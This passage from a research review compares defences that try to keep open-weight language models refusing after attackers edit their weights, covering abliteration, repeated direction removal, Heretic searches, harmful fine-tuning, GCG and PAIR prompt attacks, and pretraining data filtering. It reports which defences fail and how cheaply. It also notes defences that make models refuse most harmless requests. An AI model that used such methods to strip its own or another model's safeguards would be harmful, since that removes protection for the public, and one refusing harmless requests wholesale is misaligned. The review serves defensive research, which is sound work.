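The results of such a test vary with random choices, because a defence depends on the order of its training examples and an attack depends on which prompts the attacker uses. The researchers therefore trained each defence three times with different random seeds and ran three of the attacks three times on each trained version, which gave nine measurements per attack. Heretic and prefilling add three measurements each, for a total of 33 per defence and model.

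Repeated runs mattered most for the less stable defences. On Qwen2.5 7B, AMRA's overall score had a standard error of 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.016 for INSEP, so a single run of AMRA could have scored much higher or lower than its average.

### When low harm means a broken model

A classifier scored the harmfulness of each attacked model's answers from 0 to 1. Like a low attack success rate, a low score can come from nonsense or evasion as well as refusal. Asked how to write a controversial headline for a blog, a version of Llama 3.2 1B trained with ART replied that it wasn't sure what "controversial" meant. Asked how to make a replica document for a prank, an AMRA version of OLMo 2 1B began outputting document numbers.

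On six of the eight models, at least one rival defence had a lower harm score than INSEP, but Brugere and colleagues found that the rival had damaged the model in every case. LAT cut the harm score on Llama 3.2 1B to 0.003, but the model refused about 87 per cent of harmless requests. AMRA cut the score on Gemma 2 2B to 0.007, but only 17 per cent of the model's answers addressed the question.

Muhamed and colleagues got a similar result while looking for alternatives to DDO. One edit, which rescaled the model's output scores for words such as "I" and "Sure", reduced the success rate of projection to nearly zero. But the edited model fully answered only 8 per cent of harmless requests and scored 1.72 out of 10 for conversation.

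Brugere and colleagues combine harm with four other measures in one composite score:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / MMLU of the undefended model)

Harm is the average over the five attacks. Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the request. The score uses the lowest of the three behavioural measures, so a model can't make up for evasive answers by writing them fluently. The last term penalises lost knowledge but gives no credit for gained knowledge.

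On Qwen2.5 7B, AMRA had an average harm score of 0.063, a directness of 0.527 and an MMLU score of 0.663, down from 0.782. The composites for AMRA, the undefended model and INSEP are:

AMRA: (1 − 0.063) × 0.527 × (0.663 / 0.782) ≈ 0.42

Undefended: (1 − 0.504) × 0.949 × 1 ≈ 0.47

INSEP: (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.87

Averaging over the separate training runs instead gives nearly the same figures, including 0.864 for INSEP. AMRA would rank first on harm alone, but its composite score is lower than that of the undefended model.

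### Results on eight models

The table gives averages over the eight models. The worst-case score replaces average harm with the harm from the most effective attack on each defence and model. The last column counts the models on which a defence's ordinary composite was lower than the undefended model's.

| Version | Mean harm | Mean composite | Worst-case composite | Models below undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
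| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 3 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 2 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 2 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 | 3 |
| Undefended | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 | – |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 5 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 4 |

INSEP comes first on all three measures, so its lead does not depend on how the composite is designed, but the order of the other defences does. AMRA is second by harm, circuit breakers by mean composite, and ART by worst case. AMRA has no result for Phi-4 because it edits three attention matrices separately, and Phi-4 stores them as one.

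The worst case is closer than the mean to what an attacker would get, since anyone with the weights can try several attacks and keep the best result. On Qwen2.5 7B, LAT's composite falls from a mean of 0.533 to 0.114 in the worst case. Its harm score there was 0.002 under prefilling and 0.109 under the affine edit, but 0.862 under Heretic. By contrast, ReFAT has a lower mean composite than the undefended models but a slightly higher worst-case one. It made several of the weaker attacks more effective and Heretic, usually the strongest, somewhat less effective.

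Heretic produced the highest harm scores on all eight undefended models. On Phi-4 the harm score was only 0.097 after ordinary projection but 0.840 after Heretic. A researcher who tried only ordinary projection would have concluded that Phi-4 hardly needed a defence. Against INSEP, Heretic was among the weaker attacks, and removing several local directions was the strongest attack on four models. Brugere and colleagues expected Heretic to be weaker against INSEP because it searches among edits based on the difference in means, which INSEP shrinks.

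INSEP's results also vary by model. Its composite score was only 0.629 on Mistral 7B, where harm under the four weight edits ranged from 0.27 to 0.37. Circuit breakers had a higher worst-case score on that model (0.581 against 0.559), although about 38 per cent of the answers were incoherent. On Phi-4, INSEP raised over-refusal from about 10 to 22 per cent.

### Ordinary projection on six model families

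Muhamed and colleagues compared DDO with trained defences on a different set of models. They used two versions of the ordinary projection and two sets of harmful requests. Three automated judges scored every answer. The figures below are average attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Undefended | Circuit breakers | RepBend | LAT | ReFAT | DDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85.1 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
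| Yi 1.5 9B | 84.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7 | 77.6 | 24.8 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5 | 65.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3 | 35.2 | 81.0 | 4.2 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0 | 6.5 | 13.3 | 59.2 | 52.9 | 2.0 |

DDO is the only defence in the table that kept the success rate below 10 per cent on every model. Muhamed and colleagues also tested it on seven more models, without comparing it with other defences, and report rates below 10 per cent on all of them.

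Several of the zeros in the table come from broken models. With LAT, Yi scored 1.00 for conversation, the lowest possible mark, and fully answered 0.4 per cent of harmless requests. Qwen3 scored 2.35 and fully answered none. Muhamed and colleagues excluded defended models that produced empty or repetitive text on ten harmless prompts, but these two must have passed that check. The researchers do report the conversation scores, which show the damage.

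Yi's results with circuit breakers are misleading in another way. The success rate after projection was zero, but without any attack the defended model complied with 50.3 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 27.0 per cent for the original. RepBend raised compliance to 44.3 per cent. Editing these models made them less useful for harm, perhaps because it broke them. But an attacker doesn't need to edit a model that already complies, so the figure that matters is the higher of the rates with and without the attack.

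Circuit breakers worked almost perfectly on Llama 3 8B and hardly at all on Gemma 2 9B or Qwen3 8B. The benchmark by Brugere and colleagues shows a similar pattern. Circuit breakers cut harm after ordinary projection from 0.45 to 0.10 on Llama 3.2 1B, but left it within 0.005 of its original value on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. Two groups found this with different tests, so it is probably a real difference between model families, though neither group explains it. Muhamed and colleagues tried three to five configurations of each rival defence on every family except Llama, and the best they found for Qwen3 still left the rate at 77.6 per cent, which is some evidence against poor settings as the cause.

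Both comparisons also show that LAT can make Llama models refuse most harmless requests. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B with LAT fully answered 20.8 per cent of harmless requests that look risky, down from 94.8 per cent.

### Why ReFAT does well in one study and badly in the other

ReFAT seems to work in one comparison and make things worse in the other. The table shows how ordinary projection affects undefended models and models with ReFAT, with Yu and colleagues' original results for reference. The first two results columns are success rates in per cent, and the last is a harm score from 0 to 1.

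| Family | Yu and colleagues | Muhamed and colleagues | Brugere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 53.3 → 10.4 (Llama 3 8B) | 85.1 → 4.4 (Llama 3 8B) | 0.45 → 0.64 (Llama 3.2 1B) |
| Gemma | 92.8 → 18.8 (Gemma 7B) | 66.5 → 7.4 (Gemma 2 9B) | 0.12 → 0.57 (Gemma 2 2B) |
| Mistral | 85.6 → 21.1 (Mistral 7B) | 86.3 → 57.6 (Mistral 7B) | 0.72 → 0.59 (Mistral 7B) |

Part of the explanation is who trained the model. For Llama 3 8B, Muhamed and colleagues used a publicly released copy that had already been trained with ReFAT. Brugere and colleagues found no public code, so they wrote their own version from the paper's description and chose some details themselves, including the training data. Both groups trained Mistral themselves, and both got much weaker protection than Yu and colleagues had reported. This suggests that ReFAT is hard to reproduce, at least on some models.

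Brugere and colleagues' version may also have weakened the models' original safety training. On Phi-4, it raised harm after ordinary projection from 0.10 to 0.82, and harm under prefilling, which does not involve the refusal direction, from 0.09 to 0.51. ART and Booster had a similar effect on Phi-4, raising harm under the affine edit from 0.10 to 0.60 and 0.65 respectively. Any further training can disturb a model's existing refusals, so some of what the benchmark measures is probably the effect of retraining a model that was already fairly resistant to these attacks.

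Brugere and colleagues tried 100 configurations of ReFAT on Qwen2.5 7B to see whether better settings would help. The best they report raised the model's composite score from 0.29 to 0.40, still below that of the undefended model. The search did not vary the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

The attacks also differed. Muhamed and colleagues removed a separate direction at every layer, much as ReFAT does in training. Brugere and colleagues estimated the direction at one layer, chosen for its effect, and removed it throughout the model. ReFAT may resist the first attack better because its training uses a similar one. Muhamed and colleagues' results support this explanation. Ordinary projection succeeded on 4.4 per cent of requests to their ReFAT version of Llama, while Heretic succeeded on 85.3 per cent.

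The low attack success rate against ReFAT on Llama was also partly due to a collapse in the model's quality. The defended model scored 7.37 out of 10 for conversation before an attack and 2.46 after a single round of projection. This can be a good outcome for a developer, because only the attacker gets the degraded model. But it is weaker protection than a refusal, since a different edit may avoid the damage.

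The choice of judge is a less likely cause. Brugere and colleagues used a version of StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores how fully an answer meets a forbidden request, and Muhamed and colleagues used StrongREJECT as one of their three judges. Different judging could shift the rates but would not easily turn a large drop into a rise. Model size may matter more. Mistral is the only model the two studies share, and the Llama and Gemma models in the benchmark have only 1 and 2 billion parameters.

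### Judges and keyword matching

The judging method can still change the results for a single defence, and may explain part of the gap between Kuo and colleagues' two results for TAR. Keyword matching is also less reliable when a defence changes how a model refuses.

Brugere and colleagues checked this on 500 harmful prompts answered by INSEP and ART versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared two ways of classifying the answers, a list of 23 refusal phrases and a language model judge, and read every answer on which the two disagreed.

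The judge and the phrase list disagreed on 180 of ART's answers. The researchers sided with the judge on 173 of them, most of which were evasive. A typical evasive answer claimed not to understand the request but offered to help with it anyway. The phrase list counted 492 of the 500 answers as compliance, although many contained nothing harmful. To test whether the evasive models would give in if pressed, the researchers followed up on 163 of these answers by asking the model to continue or by repeating the request. They got no harmful text, and in 159 cases the model repeated its previous answer word for word.

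The phrase list and the judge disagreed on 54 INSEP answers. The phrase list was right on 41 of them and the judge on 12. In 37 cases, the judge had labelled a harmful answer as a refusal. One of these answers included a warning to consider the law, followed by steps for stealing a neighbour's Christmas decorations. Brugere and colleagues describe the judge as more accurate than the phrase list, but their check supports this only for ART.

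These mistakes do not directly affect the harm scores, which come from the separate classifier, but they could have weakened the attacks on ART, at least on this model. Three of the attacks choose where to estimate the refusal direction partly by counting refusals with the phrase list. If the list counts nearly every ART answer as compliance, it can hardly distinguish an edit that produces harmful answers from one that produces evasive ones. These attacks also made that choice using 40 prompts from the final harm test, which gives the attacker a small advantage against every defence.

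### How fair were the comparisons?

Both groups gave their own defence more favourable treatment than its rivals, though neither hid this.

ART is the clearest case. Kuo and colleagues chose its learning rate for training all of a model's weights, but Brugere and colleagues trained only a small adapter and found the published rate too low for that. They raised it on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B and kept the published rate on the other six models. On the two adjusted models, ART cut harm after ordinary projection from 0.45 to 0.03 and from 0.80 to 0.16. On five of the other six, harm rose. ART's place in the overall ranking may therefore depend heavily on its learning rate.

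Other rival defences also improved with tuning. In the search on Qwen2.5 7B, AMRA's composite rose from 0.42 to 0.74 and ART's from 0.61 to 0.73. Circuit breakers rose from 0.46 to 0.76, but the tuned version still had a harm score of 0.82 after ordinary projection and did well only against the other four attacks. Under the worst-case formula it would score about 0.16, less than the undefended model's 0.19. INSEP's best configuration still scored highest, at 0.95. Each result comes from a single training run, and the search optimised a score that took less compute and left out three of the five attacks.

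INSEP had some advantages of its own. The attack prompts came largely from the same public collections as INSEP's training data. The earlier test with prompts from CatQA suggests that this made little difference, but it covered only Llama 3.2 1B. Brugere and colleagues also chose INSEP's training data after comparing several collections on that model. INSEP also trains against compliant openings, which helps it with prefilling. Leaving prefilling out of the average changes little. INSEP still leads with 0.789, followed by ART with 0.540, though ART moves slightly ahead on Mistral.

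Muhamed and colleagues tried 30 configurations of DDO on each model and three to five of each rival, partly because 30 DDO runs take about an hour, while one run of a rival takes between one and 15 hours on the same hardware. The rivals still got more computing time in total. Trying more configurations might have changed the result for a method as sensitive as RepBend, whose success rate ranged from 0 to 81 per cent across the six families.

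No study has compared INSEP with DDO. Brugere and colleagues had finished their tests before DDO and Bait-and-Recover appeared. Circuit breakers, LAT and ReFAT are the only defences in both comparisons, and neither includes DeepRefusal or Extended-Refusal.

The tests also leave out larger models. The benchmark stops at 14 billion parameters and the main DDO comparison at 9 billion, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from a 72-billion-parameter model in 2024. Results differed between Llama and Qwen models of similar size, so they may not hold for models several times larger. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found that newer models resisted the edit better than their predecessors in some families but not in others, so developers can't count on a new release being safer by default.

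## Do the defences hold against attacks they were not built for?

Each of the most widely tested defences fails against at least one attack it was not built for. Some fail when the attacker measures the refusal direction more than once, and others when the attacker uses a program to search for which edit to make. Harmful fine-tuning overcame all seven defences tested against it, and rewording harmful requests still works on many models whose refusal direction is well protected.

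### Measuring again after each removal

In an ordinary projection attack, the attacker measures the defended model once and removes what they find. Muhamed and colleagues also tested an attacker who measures the edited model again, removes the difference that remains, and repeats this up to eight times.

In the earlier decoy example, a single projection left (1.92, −0.38) of the refusal signal that a later layer wrote. An attacker who measured again at that layer would find this remainder, and removing it too would leave nothing of the signal. Similarly, if a model has been trained to refuse without its usual direction, an attacker who measures again may find what the model uses instead.

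The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. Success rates are in per cent, as judged by Llama Guard 2 alone, and conversation scores are out of 10.

| Version | Success after one removal | Highest success rate | Removals needed | Conversation score, no attack | Conversation score at highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 73 | 73 | 1 | 7.89 | 7.47 |
| RepBend | 4 | 58 | 7 | 7.69 | 6.62 |
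| ReFAT | 3 | 60 | 7 | 7.37 | 3.46 |
| DDO | 0 | 65 | 5 | 7.67 | 6.17 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 | 75 | 3 | 7.73 | 7.11 |

All four defences stopped the first removal almost completely, but the attacker eventually came within 15 percentage points of the undefended rate or passed it. To help it resist repeated removal, the DDO model in this test had eight groups of decoy neurons that respond to slightly different versions of the refusal direction. The attacker still reached 75 per cent against a second eight-group model with separately tuned settings.

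The figure for circuit breakers may be too high. Llama Guard 2 flagged 32 per cent of that model's answers before any attack, whereas three judges averaged 11.3 per cent for direct requests in the main comparison.

The conversation scores also cast doubt on some of the good results against ordinary projection. RepBend's score fell from 7.69 to 4.00 after one removal but rose to 8.29 after the second. With circuit breakers, the score fell to 5.40 and then recovered to 7.19. The first removal had evidently damaged both models, which may have kept the attack's success rate low. The second removal undid the damage and raised the success rate from 4 to 20 per cent with RepBend and from 0 to 32 per cent with circuit breakers.

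Against ReFAT, by contrast, the attack's success rate stayed below 10 per cent for the first six removals, and the model's conversation score never rose above 4.40 once the attack began. The attack eventually got past the refusals, but the resulting model wrote poorly.

INSEP has not had an equivalent test. In their attacks, Brugere and colleagues measured the defended model but did not measure it again after the edit. They write that INSEP makes the direction harder to estimate but "is not an impossibility result against every attacker".

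### Letting a search choose the edit

Heretic tries many edits and keeps the most successful, so it depends less on a good estimate of the refusal direction. It can keep an edit that works even if the direction removed doesn't represent refusal.

Muhamed and colleagues ran 200 trials of Heretic on each version of Llama 3 8B and recorded the highest success rate. The figures are percentages, and results varied by about 3 percentage points between repeated searches.

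| Version | Ordinary projection | Heretic |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| DDO | 1.8 | 18.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 |
| LAT | 6.8 | 82.3 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 |

The five defences are within 6 points of one another against ordinary projection, but two of them give almost no protection against Heretic. A developer who had tested only ordinary projection could not have identified those two.

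Muhamed and colleagues suggest that RepBend does better than DDO because training spreads refusal over many parameters, while a small edit like DDO's is easier to locate and undo. This can't be the whole explanation, because LAT and ReFAT also train the model and did far worse than DDO. The kind of training may also matter. RepBend and circuit breakers change how the model represents harmful content, while LAT and ReFAT mainly teach it to keep refusing when something disturbs its activations. The results fit this explanation, but they come from four trained defences on one model.

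RepBend's result of 1.3 per cent may also be specific to Llama 3. On Mistral 7B, even ordinary projection succeeded against RepBend on 81 per cent of requests.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried to defend against Heretic specifically, by combining DDO with further changes to weights that Heretic does not edit. Heretic succeeded on 58.7 per cent of requests to this version, compared with 18.0 per cent for plain DDO, so knowing which weights an attack edits was not enough to stop it.

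Circuit breakers gave similar results on the eight models in the benchmark by Brugere and colleagues. The defence's average harm score rose from 0.28 under ordinary projection to 0.57 under Heretic. INSEP's score was 0.08 under both attacks, but this is not a hard test of generalisation, because Heretic, like ordinary projection, relies on the difference in means.

The attack that removes several local directions is a better test, because INSEP's training never targets those directions. The attack's average harm score was 0.11 against INSEP and 0.42 against the undefended models. This is good evidence that a defence against one kind of projection can also work against another.

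### Harmful fine-tuning

An attacker who fine-tunes the model doesn't need to locate refusal in its activations. Each training step changes the weights to make harmful answers more likely, so fine-tuning can weaken refusal even if no measurement of the activations would locate it.

Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B on harmful examples for 100 steps. The table compares the resulting harm scores, from 0 to 1, with those from the most effective abliteration attack on each version.

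| Version | Strongest abliteration attack | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0.286 | 0.705 |
| AMRA | 0.527 | 0.716 |
| INSEP | 0.146 | 0.717 |
| Undefended | 0.832 | 0.727 |
| Booster | 0.701 | 0.759 |
| ART | 0.049 | 0.762 |
| ReFAT | 0.637 | 0.769 |
| LAT | 0.004 | 0.790 |

After fine-tuning, every defended model scored within 0.07 of the undefended one, and four of the seven did worse, including Booster, which was built to resist harmful fine-tuning. LAT had the lowest score under abliteration only because the model refused everything, and fine-tuning evidently reversed this blanket refusal too.

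Abliteration was the more harmful of the two attacks on the undefended model. The defences mostly changed which attack worked better. An attacker who could choose either attack would get a harm score of 0.83 from the undefended model and 0.71 to 0.79 from the defended ones.

This was a single small model, but a study of a related problem found a similar result in a larger one. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods of unlearning, which trains a model to lose knowledge rather than to refuse, on Llama 3 8B. On a test of hazardous biology knowledge, the original model scored 0.70, and unlearning lowered this to between 0.24 and 0.32. After the most effective of six tampering attacks, seven of the eight models scored between 0.57 and 0.71. Fine-tuning could undo the unlearning within 16 steps.

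The score of the eighth method, TAR, rose only to 0.36. But Che and colleagues found that the TAR model's writing was often not fluent, and it scored 0.12 for conversation on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

### Should a defence have to survive fine-tuning?

Muhamed et al. and Brugere et al. both exclude fine-tuning from their threat models. Muhamed et al. argue that running a public tool that needs no training is the easiest and most common way to remove refusals. Abliteration requires two lists of prompts and enough memory to run the model, while fine-tuning requires examples of harmful answers, more memory, and some skill in choosing settings. If most people who would abliterate a model would not fine-tune it instead, a defence against abliteration alone would still prevent many modified copies.

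The weakness in this argument is that most users don't have to modify a model themselves. Muhamed and colleagues cite Sokhansanj's audit, which found over 8,600 open-weight models with altered safeguards in public repositories. More than half were in a format suited to home computers, and there were tens of millions of tracked downloads. The average user's skill therefore matters less than whether someone skilled is willing to publish a fine-tuned model.

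These attacks may not require much skill either. Che and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on as few as ten examples overcame its safeguards.

Brugere and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a separate threat and add that it "fails to differentiate defenses", since all of them did about equally badly against it. This is a good reason to leave fine-tuning out of a ranking, but knowing that every defence failed is very useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

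Research on defences against fine-tuning has left out abliteration, as Kuo and colleagues showed when they abliterated models protected by SEAM and TAR. Research on defences against abliteration has likewise left out fine-tuning.

Excluding fine-tuning is therefore fair in a study of how refusal works or whether a method protects it from projection, but not in a test of whether a published model will keep refusing. To keep it refusing, a developer would have to combine defences, as Kuo and colleagues did with TAR and ART. Fine-tuning still succeeded on 43 per cent of requests to their model.

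### Rewording the request

Prompt attacks don't change a model's weights, so they also work on models that users can reach only through a company's servers. Muhamed and colleagues tested two main kinds on Llama 3 8B: GCG, which uses strings of apparent nonsense, and PAIR, which uses a second language model to reframe the request while keeping its aim. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Version | GCG | PAIR |
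|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 27.7 | 55.1 |
| DDO, corrected for over-refusal | 0.4 | 36.3 |
| RepBend | 0.6 | 38.8 |
| DDO | 1.7 | 37.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| LAT | 8.0 | 34.6 |
| ReFAT | 30.6 | 30.0 |

GCG almost never succeeded against DDO, although DDO's developers designed it to stop a different attack. They think it worked because GCG suppresses the refusal signal and the decoy neurons restore some of it. ReFAT's result is harder to explain, because GCG succeeded slightly more often here with ReFAT than without a defence, whereas Yu and colleagues had reported that ReFAT halved GCG's success rate on the same base model.

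PAIR still succeeded on at least 30 per cent of requests against every defence. Muhamed and colleagues say that such attacks get around refusal through meaning rather than the geometry of the activations, and that DDO offers no advantage against them. This is too pessimistic about DDO, which lowered PAIR's success rate by 19 points, about as much as the other defences did. Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with the work of Yu and colleagues, who found that rewording, too, moves activations against the refusal direction.

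Both observations could be correct if rewording keeps the model from representing a request as harmful. The refusal signal would then be weak because nothing triggered it, whereas GCG suppresses the signal after the model has represented the request as harmful. This is plausible because Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Protecting the refusal direction would then do little against rewording, because there would be too little signal to protect.

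Muhamed and colleagues recommend separate classifiers that check the user's input, but someone running the model on their own machine can leave them out.

### What a failed attack can prove

A failed attack shows only that the model resisted that attack. Che and colleagues point out that the worst behavior testers manage to produce is a lower bound on the worst the model can do. They borrow from engineering the principle of testing a structure under heavier loads than it should ever carry, and propose testing language models by changing their weights and activations as well as their inputs.

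In their tests, using circuit breakers for unlearning lowered the biology score to 0.26. The best of five prompt attacks raised it only to 0.28, so a tester who relied on prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 0.66.

They also looked for patterns in which attacks succeeded against which models. Three factors accounted for 89 per cent of the variation, so a model's resistance to one attack often helps predict its resistance to others. But the largest factor separated fine-tuning on harmful or hazardous material from all the other attacks, so resistance to those attacks is a poor guide to resistance to this kind of fine-tuning. Their six tampering attacks did not include projection of a refusal direction, so it is unclear where abliteration would fall in this pattern.

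TAR's history shows the risk of relying on a defence's first tests. Tamirisa and colleagues wrote in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that TAR was the first method to prove robust under the red-teaming they considered. A few months later, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues, examined how such claims are evaluated. The projection results of Kuo and colleagues and the fluency problems Che and colleagues observed appeared only when other groups tested TAR in other ways.

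Measuring a model's activations can't replace testing its behaviour. Brugere and colleagues cite work by Bailey and colleagues showing that a model's activations can be reshaped without changing its behaviour. A defence that relies on a particular structure in latent space, such as a detector that reads a harmfulness direction, could therefore stop working without any visible change in the model's answers. INSEP defends a model by reshaping its activations in this way, so Brugere and colleagues insist on measuring what the model does after an attack.

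Developers do not seem to test their models this way routinely. Che and colleagues note that Meta reportedly used no tampering attacks in its tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were comprehensively evaluating the risks that remain after someone removes the safeguards.

### A guarantee or a higher cost?

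No defence can guarantee that a model will keep refusing when the attacker controls every weight, because the attacker could, in principle, turn it into any other model with the same architecture, including one that never refuses. At most, a proof could show that this takes some minimum effort, and none of the defences discussed here has such a proof.

DDO's overlap bound is the closest thing to a guarantee, but it covers a single fixed measurement. Muhamed and colleagues say it does not extend to an attacker who measures again. To turn the bound into a limit on harmful answers, they also need a further assumption:

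success rate under attack ≤ success rate without attack + Lε

Here ε is the largest possible overlap between the attacker's directions and refusal, and L is the most that compliance can rise per unit of overlap. With a success rate of 0.4 per cent before the attack, an overlap of 0.25 and L = 1, the limit would be 25.4 per cent. With L = 4, it would be over 100 per cent, which would be meaningless. L is an assumption of the model and cannot be calculated from the overlap bound.

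If a defence can only increase the effort an attack takes, researchers need a way to measure that effort. The simplest measure is computing time, and by that measure the increase is small. Each round of measurement and removal takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, so the seven rounds needed against RepBend would take about a quarter of an hour. One RepBend training run takes the defender about five hours. A Heretic search of 200 trials takes 30 to 60 minutes. Muhamed and colleagues say both attacks are fully automated and require no expertise in machine learning.

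An attacker also pays in the quality of the resulting model, and here the defences differ more. Muhamed and colleagues express the value of an attack to the attacker as:

value = A − λ max(0, τ − U) − c

A is the success rate, U is the model's quality after the attack, τ is the lowest quality the attacker will accept, λ is the penalty for each point below τ, and c is the cost of the attack. Suppose the attacker wants a conversation score of at least 6, sets λ to 0.1, and ignores c. The best result against RepBend has a value of 0.58, with no penalty because its score of 6.62 is above 6. The best result against ReFAT has a success rate of 0.60, but its score of 3.46 reduces the value to 0.60 − 0.1 × 2.54, or about 0.35.

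They also propose a simpler measure, the highest success rate an attacker can reach while keeping quality above a chosen level. We can calculate it from their results for repeated removal, counting the unattacked model as one of the attacker's options. The figures are in per cent.

| Version | Conversation score of at least 7 | Conversation score of at least 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 73 | 73 |
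| Circuit breakers | 75 | 75 |
| RepBend | 43 | 58 |
| DDO | 28 | 65 |
| ReFAT | 0 | 0 |

DDO gives an attacker much less than the undefended model does if they require a conversation score of 7, but nearly as much if they accept 6. ReFAT looks perfect here because every removal badly damaged the model. However, Heretic succeeded on 85.3 per cent of requests to the same model, and Muhamed and colleagues did not measure its conversation score afterwards. If the model stayed fluent, the true success rate against ReFAT would be near 85 per cent.

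The measure is only as good as the set of attacks it covers, because an attacker can always switch to an easier one. However hard INSEP makes it to estimate a direction, 100 fine-tuning steps are enough to get harmful answers from the defended Llama 3.2 1B. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common framework for such tests, running several fine-tuning attacks against a model and scoring both its harmfulness and its remaining ability. Adding computing time, the number of training examples and the number of failed attempts would show which attack takes the least effort to reach a given success rate at a given quality.

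Once an attacker shares a modified model, the computing time the attack took, even if measured well, is spread over many users. For this reason, Brugere and colleagues allow their attacker unlimited computing time. If an attack takes an hour and a thousand people download the result, it works out to less than four seconds of computing time per person.

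## What protection is left once refusal has been removed?

Most of the defences described so far try to keep a model unwilling to help with harmful requests. An attacker who overcomes that unwillingness gets whatever the model knows. But a projection only deletes part of an activation, so it can't add facts the model never learned. If a model has never read about a dangerous procedure, abliteration may make it attempt an answer, but the answer will probably be wrong. Developers can therefore limit what a model knows as well as what it is willing to say. Fool's Gold instead leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model to give false answers once someone removes its refusals.

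### Filtering the training data

Language models learn most of their facts during pretraining, from hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their filter searched each document for terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with at least two of these terms went to a classifier, which judged whether to keep them. More than 90 per cent of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, which was 8.4 per cent of the main training data.

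The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent, so they left out questions that other models could guess from the choices alone. They also used a version that scored each answer without showing the model the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They lost no measurable ability on unrelated subjects.

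The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not improve the filtered models' scores, as we would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

The 10,000-step attack was not large, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing time, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That cost would stop many individuals, but attackers who share the resulting model need to pay it only once.

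The study did not test abliteration, because its models were not chat models and had no trained refusals to remove. The case that filtering protects against abliteration therefore rests on the argument that a projection adds no knowledge to a model.

An attacker can also supply the knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breakers made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model adds little here, because someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves. That holds for looking up a fact, but a model that can explain or combine several papers might still help a reader who couldn't understand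 them alone.

### How quickly can a model learn what it missed?

A harmless document can contain a few sentences on a forbidden subject, so removing whole documents from the training data either misses those sentences or discards useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

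A developer can limit a model's knowledge of a subject and still train it to refuse questions about that subject, even though we might expect the model to have trouble recognising them. This holds at least when the developer filters tokens from the training data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

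*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and also trained the model against them. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, one step lowered the probability the model gave to some of the removed documents. The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. Changes in loss are relative to an unfiltered model, and a higher loss means worse answers. The last column shows how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

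| Method | Loss on medical questions | Loss on biology questions | Medical tokens needed, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 |

With unlearning, the model gave the worst medical answers before the attack, but it recovered almost as quickly as with filtering alone. How badly a model answers at release is evidently a poor guide to how quickly it can recover. Suppression increased the training needed for recovery 20-fold, to 2.09 million tokens, but that is only about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data.

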